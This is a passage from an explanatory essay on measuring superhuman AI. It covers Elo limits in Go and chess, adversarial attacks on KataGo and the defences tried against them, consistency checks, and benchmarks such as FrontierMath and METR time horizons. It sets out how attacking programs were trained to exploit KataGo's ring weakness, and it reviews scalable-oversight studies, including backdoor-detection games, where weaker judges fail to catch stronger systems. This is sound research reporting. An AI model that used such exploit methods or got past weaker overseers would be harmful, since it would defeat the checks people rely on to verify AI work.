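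Another participant, lightvector, objected that the same argument would fail in chess. A chess game has only two steps, from a loss to a draw and from a draw to a win, so the argument would limit the whole range of chess strength to at most 800 Elo points. But a casual player rated 1400 is about 1,400 points below the best humans. Chess players can make many small mistakes that don't change the theoretical result but make a losing mistake more likely later, and the same may be true of the last point in Go.

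In the same thread, lightvector and moha argued over a hypothetical example in which four players lose an average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points per game to small errors, with little variation. If the player with the smaller total always wins the last half point, each beats the next more than 90% of the time. The best and worst players are then more than 1,100 Elo points apart, although their average errors differ by only 0.35 points per game. moha doubted that such players would get very different ratings, because they would do almost equally well against a wide range of other opponents.

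A participant called hyperpape took the example to its extreme by imagining one perfect game of about 200 moves and a different player for each move, who plays perfectly except for a losing mistake at that point. When two of these players meet and follow that game, the one whose mistake comes first always loses. If each step from one player to the next counts for at least 400 Elo points, the full range spans some 80,000 points, even though each player can make only one mistake. Ordinary opponents would hardly ever reach those mistakes and couldn't tell the players apart, so the size of the gap depends on who else is in the rating pool.

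lightvector thought that the real distance to perfect play in Go was finite and not absurdly large, but that the last few points could easily be worth more than 400 Elo each. He suggested studying the question on boards between 7×7 and 11×11.

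## Can people still find mistakes in superhuman programs?

hyperpape's imaginary Go players each had one mistake that ordinary opponents would hardly ever reach. KataGo has a real weakness of this kind, and normal games so rarely lead to it that nobody is known to have exploited it for years. In 2022 researchers began training programs to look for such weaknesses. The best known of these programs wins nearly all its games against KataGo and loses to beginners.

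### An opponent trained against one engine

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe the method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attacking program trains much as KataGo did, except that it plays a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The frozen copy doesn't learn from its losses, and only the attacker's moves go into the training data.

When it searches, the attacker also predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. This requires running the network on chosen positions but not seeing its parameters, so anyone with a copy of the program can do it.

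The attacker started with random parameters, and a random player almost never beats KataGo, so it first trained against an early, weaker version that didn't search. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and finally to ones that searched more and more positions per move.

A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first successful attacker exploited this rule. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passed. The attacker then passed too and won. The attacker trained for about 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took, and won 99.9% of its games. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result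 could still change, the attacker lost every game.

Repeating the training against the corrected KataGo produced a much more serious attack. The table shows this attack's results against the uncorrected KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker searched 600 positions per move, and its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than 128 positions per move, and that at 512 it leads the world's top player by more than 600 Elo points. They base this on a chain of ratings through other engines. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on a high-end home computer.

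### The ring

In Go, connected stones form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere.

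In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its winning chance at over 90% before move 10. The attacker started the small group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

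More search gives KataGo limited protection, because the attacker learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of games where KataGo searched little, its last chance to save the game came about six moves before the capture. When it searched 10 million positions, that chance came about eight moves before the capture. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and had it search a billion positions from each, and it still chose a losing move every time.

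Another test shows how closely the error depends on the ring. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone opened or closed the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo. Because he played so few games, his true win rate could be as low as 68% at 95% confidence, but even that would be extraordinary. He also won games in which he gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones.

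Shin Jinseo, a far stronger player than Pelrine, needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo with ordinary play in July 2026. The two matches used different versions of KataGo on different hardware, but which side should get a handicap, and how large a fair one would be, still depends on whether the human knows the trap.

The attacker plays very badly against people. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A beginner on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker's search predicted these opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of them would have helped much.

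Novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices. Because these results are so intransitive, adding rating leads along the chain gives an absurd answer. The attacker's score of 97.3% against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 623 points. Adding KataGo's lead of at least 600 points over the top human would put the attacker more than 1,200 points above that player.

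Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer David Wu, posting as lightvector, recalls that the problem with ring-shaped groups was first noticed around 2020 or 2021, and that the other engines he tested had it too. But before the attacker, nobody could reliably produce such groups.

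### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on the weakness by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new network searching 1,600 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

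In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from Wu's training and two defences of their own. One defence was an arms race that started from KataGo's June 2022 network. An attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker.

The other defence was a different type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional and mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might evaluate a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new engine with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board.

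They then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute compared with the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Wu's training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Wu's training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Wu's training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
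| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu's training taught KataGo to defend reliably against the original attacker, and the final network from the arms race beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The new attackers mostly won with rings of a slightly different shape or size. These rings are no harder for a human to defend against than the original ones.

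One attacker found a different trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then uses a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. The trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more.

There are two reasons for caution about the vision transformer result. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this engine reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 positions per move, and their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman. The attacker also used more than four times as much computing as the engine, mostly to train the original attacker it was built on. But the original attacker had never played a transformer before, and it still won 2.5% of its games against this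 one at 512 positions per move, so convolution is unlikely to be the main cause of the weakness. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, had suggested convolution as the cause but withdrew the suggestion.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which both sides share the same misjudgments and so may never exploit them.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with only 5% as much computing as the arms-race network, won 81% of its games against that network at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The arms race also made the network weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo's original network beat the final arms-race network 66% of the time, a lead of 115 Elo points.

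KataGo has changed since these tests, and a major release in the summer of 2026 added support for transformers. Results for the 2023 and 2024 networks can't show whether the current ones can still be beaten with rings. The 2024 experiment is a good reason not to assume that transformers alone will solve the problem.

Other researchers have looked for attacks that require less computation and for similar weaknesses in other games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't train an attacker but searches for situations in which a program plays badly. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studies programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Some programs were closely matched against each other, but their results differed by 28 points, apparently percentage points, against an opponent that learned to exploit them. That opponent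 trained only once against each program, so part of the gap could be luck.

### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Training an attacker can take thousands of GPU-days. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a much simpler method to find an engine's mistakes. If two chess positions must have the same value and the engine gives them different values, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. An amateur can recognise the error without knowing the correct value.

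They applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero:

- **Swapped colours:** White gets Black's position and Black gets White's. The player to move faces the same problem as before.
- **Turned board:** If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the position.
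- **Recommended move:** Playing the engine's own best move should leave its evaluation almost unchanged, because the evaluation already assumes best play.

Leela searched 400 positions to produce each evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Fluri and colleagues used 200,000 randomly generated positions for the turned-board check and 400,000 positions from a game database for each of the others. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

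| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Leela made errors that large in about 120 of the 400,000 recommended-move tests. In one position from a master game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White now had a chance to force checkmate.

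When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell to between a third and a seventh of the original number. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the discrepancy larger. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish also failed some cases of every check, but it evaluates positions on a different scale, so its failure rates can't be compared directly with Leela's.

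These rates overstate how often Leela would go wrong in a serious game, where it would search far more than 400 positions per move. The turned-board positions are also artificial, since master games rarely reach positions without pawns. A wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move, because an engine that overrates every move by the same amount still chooses the best one.

Passing the checks would prove very little. An engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four, even if it couldn't play chess. An engine could also misjudge a type of position the same way from every side, and turning the board or swapping the colours wouldn't expose the error. Fluri and colleagues, who also tried the method on legal judgments and forecasts by language models, warn that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors.

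### KataGo on endings with exact answers

Late in a game of Go, the board sometimes breaks up into small, separate battles. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used a solver that analyses each battle on its own and combines the results to find every winning move. They started with 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point, so a one-point mistake loses the game.

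They also tested KataGo on modified versions of the puzzles with more clearly separated battles, and on two larger sets of easier positions. The table shows the share of positions in which a strong KataGo network found a winning move, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
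| Positions from perfect play of nine modified puzzles | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

More search helped at first, but as the limit rose towards 102,400 positions per move, the success rate began to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo spent almost all of its search on a losing move after the first 25,600 positions. In another, it chose a winning move with a short search but a losing one with a longer search. It rated all the moves as likely to win, including the losing ones, so its choice was partly luck.

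Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from won positions, with KataGo searching 500 positions per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games from the 126 positions and in all the games from the simplified puzzle. Many of its mistakes came in long corridors, where several moves have similar values. It often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

These results prove that KataGo makes mistakes even in some quite simple endings. They are weak evidence of its margin over people, because no humans took the test. A one-point error would also rarely matter in a normal game if KataGo gains about 18 points on a professional.

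Researchers can easily overestimate how close a program is to perfect play when they can only compare it with other players. Husna and Müller give the example of Awari, a relative of Oware. A complete solution of Awari showed that its two best programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Longer analysis also exposes some of KataGo's earlier mistakes on small Go boards. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings considered draws in the 2024 edition are still considered draws, but that the evaluations of some other variations have changed greatly.

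### Average strength and the worst case

"Superhuman" usually describes how well an engine does against normal opponents. Elo leads, break-even handicaps and average losses per move are all averages of that performance. They remain valid despite the ring trap, since a professional who has never studied it will still lose to KataGo.

Judging an engine by its worst case can also seem unfair. The attacker trained for the equivalent of years against an opponent that couldn't learn from its losses. Nobody can train a program this way against a human champion such as Shin Jinseo, so a champion's worst case is unknown. A person would also soon stop falling for the same trick.

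Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that avoids part of this problem. In their test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything can let an ordinary competent player take over from the engine at any point in a game. The engine fails if that player would consistently and deliberately get a much better result than the engine. KataGo clearly fails, because even an amateur would save the ring almost every time.

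Game theory has a stricter measure, exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would score against a player than against perfect play. In Go, two perfect players who took each colour equally often would each score 50%. The attacker scored 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50. At 10 million positions, it is probably still at least about 22 points. These are minimums because a better attacker might win more often.

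Average results also depend on how many opponents know the weakness. Suppose an engine scores 99.9% against ordinary professionals, a lead of 1,200 Elo points, but only 10% against professionals who know a trap. If one opponent in 20 knows it, the engine's overall score is:

0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 10% = 95.4%

Its measured lead over the whole group falls to 527 points, although the engine itself hasn't changed.

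Average strength is the more useful measure for someone who studies ordinary games with KataGo, because nobody is trying to mislead it. The worst case matters more when people can play the same version repeatedly for a prize or a ranking. One player may find a trick that others can copy, as Pelrine did from the attacker's games. If a superhuman engine must reliably beat the best humans in even games, the bot he played on KGS was superhuman only while its opponents didn't know about the ring.

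## What does this imply for testing AI that outperforms people at other work?

Games make it unusually easy to tell whether a program has done well. The rules are fixed, so a win today means the same as a win in 1997. Nobody disputes who won, and a beginner can confirm a checkmate that only a superhuman engine could have found. When people can no longer compete, the program can play against copies and earlier versions of itself. It can also play from the same starting position a million times, and the position will still work as a test.

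Most other work lacks the advantages that games have for testing. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a report on a new market. No rules define a good report, and two managers may disagree about which of two reports is better. A copy of the system can write a third report, but that doesn't settle which one is best. If the company publishes the task as a test, the answers may end up in the next system's training data.

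Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer. How far beyond human ability a test can measure them depends mainly on what determines success.

### Answers a computer can check

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a mathematics test with problems written by experts and answers checked by a program. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports a best score of 6.3% (3 of 48 problems) in July 2025 on Tier 4, the hardest group. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a best score of 38%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI claims 98%, which matches 40 of the 41 problems that are now private (97.6%). LLM Reference, a site that republishes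 test results, lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run by Epoch AI on 29 September.

Tier 4 can therefore no longer distinguish between the strongest models. A score of 97.6% is only one problem short of 100%, and by the method used for AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record, a perfect score on 41 problems would show only that a model solves at least 93% of similar problems.

It is also unclear which human to compare the models with. In chess, the best human is one person, but the FrontierMath problems cover most major branches of mathematics. A model could therefore beat every individual mathematician on the whole set and still lose on each problem to a specialist in that area.

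The answer key is also less reliable than the rules of chess. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June update corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If the old key had counted correct answers to all 19 as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%. The rise from 6.3% to 98% compares scores on two versions of the test.

One way to keep a test useful is to set problems that no person has solved. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this where a computer can still check the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming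 language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to work.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different software around the model, and it solved three more.

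| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the official run. The official score of 3% therefore describes Astra at one budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

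Although human ability doesn't limit the scores on this test, the scores aren't calibrated against it. Everyone's score was zero when the test began, and nobody knows how many hours specialists had spent on each problem. A solution proves that a model did something people had not managed, which is a kind of lower bound. Turning that into a margin would require knowing how often mathematicians solve such problems with similar effort.

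The models also have to translate their proofs into Lean, which mathematicians normally don't do. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its written proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. This was mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. A model may therefore find a proof but fail to translate it within the budget.

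Tests with checkable answers measure best when the model neither succeeds nor fails almost every time, just as games measure best when the players are evenly matched. Astra's scores of 98% and 3%, both from the same week, are close to these extremes.

### Effects on other people

Some work succeeds if it changes what other people do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

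This kind of test can still work after AI has passed the best humans. An argument can persuade a donor who doesn't understand why it works, just as an engine can beat a Go player who doesn't understand its moves. The test also measures the margin in a meaningful unit, money raised.

The margin depends on the circumstances. If canvassers could persuade 40% of people to give, no persuader could succeed three times as often. The same skill would then produce a smaller ratio, much as draws compress the Elo scale in chess. The ratio could also shrink if people learned to recognise the AI's methods, as Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo. Raising more money also doesn't show that the arguments were true, so the test measures persuasion but not the quality of the advice.

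### Human time as a unit

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the simplest form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

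Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the Elo formula with tasks as the opponents and the logarithm of human time as each task's rating.

For example, a model with a 16-hour horizon and b = 1 would complete 80% of tasks that take people four hours, but only 20% of those that take 64 hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. He adds that models have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks when the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

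High success rates are hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model could score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Computer crashes would limit a program's score in the same way in a 17,000-game match.

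METR also warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its original set of tasks. A model that completes nearly all the tasks leaves few failures to fit the curve to, just as winning every game sets no upper limit on a rating lead. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect these high estimates more. When METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, while those of older ones changed less.

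The human times are a further source of error. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and uses estimates where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

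The rate of progress is much more certain. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because doubling every human time also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the ratios between models unchanged, just as adding 500 points to every Elo rating changes no prediction. The main risk to this estimate is that METR may have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

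Even if human times were measured perfectly, they wouldn't be a uniform scale of difficulty for AI, just as a knight isn't worth a fixed number of Elo points. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

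METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. That raises the 16-hour limit, but somebody still has to time people on very long tasks or guess how long they would take. METR has also pointed out that most human projects lasting months involve several people, while the tasks in its original set are for one person. It isn't obvious which human achievement a three-year horizon would correspond to.

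### Scores that only compare models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number for each model, much as rating software combines the results of many games. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the leading scores in September 2026 were 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Like a list of engine ratings, the index ranks models and tracks their progress but doesn't measure how far above or below people they are. It also hides differences between types of work. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

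In principle, people could take the same tests and be placed on the scale. But the index works because models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at the others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves the cause unresolved. Models may share some general ability, or companies may improve every area before each release. Neither explanation necessarily applies to people. A brilliant mathematician who can't program would place much higher on the scale if judged by the mathematics tests than by the programming tests.

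Chess shows why it matters to collect human results early, since any estimate of a modern engine's rating against people now depends on much older programs. Researchers can still time experts on today's AI tests and give the same tasks to people and models while both succeed at some of them. They won't be able to do this for a task once no expert remembers how to do it without AI.

### Why human judgement fails first

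Much work can be judged only by whether a competent person thinks it is good. This kind of test is the first to stop working as AI improves, because the judge has to recognise quality without relying on a computer, a donor or a clock.

Suppose a reviewer notices simple errors in legal advice but misses subtle ones. A junior lawyer makes eight simple errors and two subtle ones. Systems A and B make no simple errors, but A makes four subtle errors and B makes one. The reviewer correctly rates both systems above the lawyer, but gives them equal marks although A makes four times as many errors as B. A third system that makes one simple error and no subtle ones would rank below both, although it makes fewer errors than A. Crafty had the same problem when it marked Kasparov's winning bishop move as a mistake.

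Judges don't have to be as capable as the person or system they judge. Checking a proof, for example, is usually easier than finding it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and Epoch's newsletter on reasoning tests recommends using such established procedures more. A business strategy is harder to judge, because it may take years to find out whether it works, and its author may be the only one who understands why it should.

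In METR's November update, models did poorly on two tests of judgement. They designed new tests for AI, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are easy to interpret if the models are worse than their judges. But a model much better than its judges could get the same results if its test designs looked useless to people who didn't understand them, or if the correct scores for the arguments came from human opinion.

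Persuasion makes human judgement even less reliable. If an AI system can persuade better than experts, judges may give its work high marks because the explanation is convincing. Chess engines don't raise this problem because the rules of the game determine who wins.

### Which substitutes carry over from games?

Handicaps carry over well to other work. A tester can limit the AI's computing power, money or time, or give people more of them, until both sides do equally well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a version of this called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI system would achieve the same improvement.

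METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The break-even budgets ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively, while the apparent gains of two older models were due to chance.

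So the best model was a better buy than people at budgets below $3,300 but a worse one above that. The same reversal happened in chess when Anand lost to Rebel 10 in fast games but beat it in slow ones. AI may therefore be better than people at a task on one budget but not on another. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, so the exact break-even budgets are unreliable.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as part of the AI. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar game-like environments function. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The second set-up also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. When a model succeeds on almost every level, counting its actions can still show differences.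 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

A low score at a fixed computing budget also doesn't prove that a model can't do the work. Epoch observes that multiplying the budget by a given factor usually improves performance by a fixed amount at best, and that nobody knows the best way to use the extra computing. Testing at several budgets would produce a curve, like the ones Jones drew for Hex, which would allow a more useful comparison than any single score.

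Consistency checks can also be used to test AI on other work, because the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. Fluri and colleagues tried them on language models from 2023. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, then to be consistent it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. GPT-4 broke rules of this kind, for instance by predicting that sporting records would get worse in some later years. When GPT-3.5-turbo was asked to decide on bail, it sometimes became more likely to grant it when the suspect had committed more crimes.

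Newer models may do better on those particular checks, but good results would prove no more than they do for a chess engine. Most work also has fewer exact rules to base checks on than chess, where swapping the colours on the board never changes which side should win. Changing the names in a contract, for example, can alter its legal meaning.

Problems with known answers can serve the same purpose as solved chess endings. A tester can hide a known fault in a program or ask for a result that researchers haven't published yet. These tests show whether the model makes mistakes that its usual judges would miss. They don't show how often it would make such mistakes on other problems, because problems with known answers tend to be easier than those without. This may account for part of the gap between Astra's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has known answers, and the Erdős set, which began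 without them.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

If people can't judge an AI system directly, other AI systems might help them. Researchers test this idea with judges who know less than the system they assess, and withhold the correct answer from those judges.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two strong models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. This is encouraging, but these judges lacked information rather than skill. Quotations from the story can supply that information, while a beginner who hears two engines argue about a position may still be unable to follow either of them.

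In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong "student" models on answers from weaker "supervisors". They measured the performance gap between each supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, then calculated how much of that gap the student recovered. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% with supervisors close to their own size. For a given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student became stronger and the margin between them grew.

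People could test such an AI through a chain of judges, checking a system slightly better than themselves, which then checks the next. This resembles the rating chains that link old and new engines, and it has similar weaknesses. If each of five checks works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all five work only 59% of the time. If every judge also prefers confident answers to correct ones, adding more judges won't correct the bias.

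Engels and colleagues (2025) studied chains of overseers in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and used Elo ratings to describe how performance in that game depends on general ability. They used results from four such games to calculate how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability with intermediate overseers.

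| Oversight game | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the systems are stronger. The games are simplified, and the calculation assumes that the fitted curves hold outside the models tested. But the large differences between the games suggest that supervision does not stop working at the same rating gap for every task. The gap depends on whether a weaker judge can catch a stronger system's mistakes in that task.

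### How good a guide are games?

A game-playing program can keep improving long after comparisons with people stop showing it. AlphaGo Zero was clearly stronger than Master, but even games against professionals would hardly have revealed the difference. A language model may likewise still be improving after its scores against people have stopped rising.

AI is most likely to outperform people at work where a computer can determine the result, because training then doesn't depend on human judgement. Epoch AI predicted that reasoning models would first become superhuman at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Mathematics in Lean is close to a game in this respect, because the rules are fixed, a program checks each proof, and a model can make as many attempts as its owner can afford.

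Critics argue that most work isn't like the tasks used to test AI. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) lists differences that METR acknowledges between its original tasks and real ones. A computer scores all of METR's original tasks, no other agents take part, resources are seldom limited, and few mistakes have serious consequences. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that preferring tasks that can be scored automatically biases the tests towards clear-cut work and makes AI look more capable than it is.

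OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this criticism. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By then, METR's chart already showed another company's model succeeding half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours. The OpenAI agents' success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's tasks and time estimates differ from METR's, so these figures don't show exactly how much METR's tests overstate real performance. But they show that a time horizon measured on one kind of work can't simply be applied to another.

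Outside games, self-play is also much harder to reproduce than automatic scoring. AlphaZero automatically got a correct result from every game it played. Nobody can try millions of business strategies to see which succeed, and a model that grades its own strategies may reward the same misjudgements that produced them.

Even without self-play, a model can sometimes outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the moves in human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. They did this by playing the most probable move instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities. If 40% of players find the best move and the rest are split evenly among five different mistakes, a model that reproduces those proportions plays the best move 40% of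 the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time.

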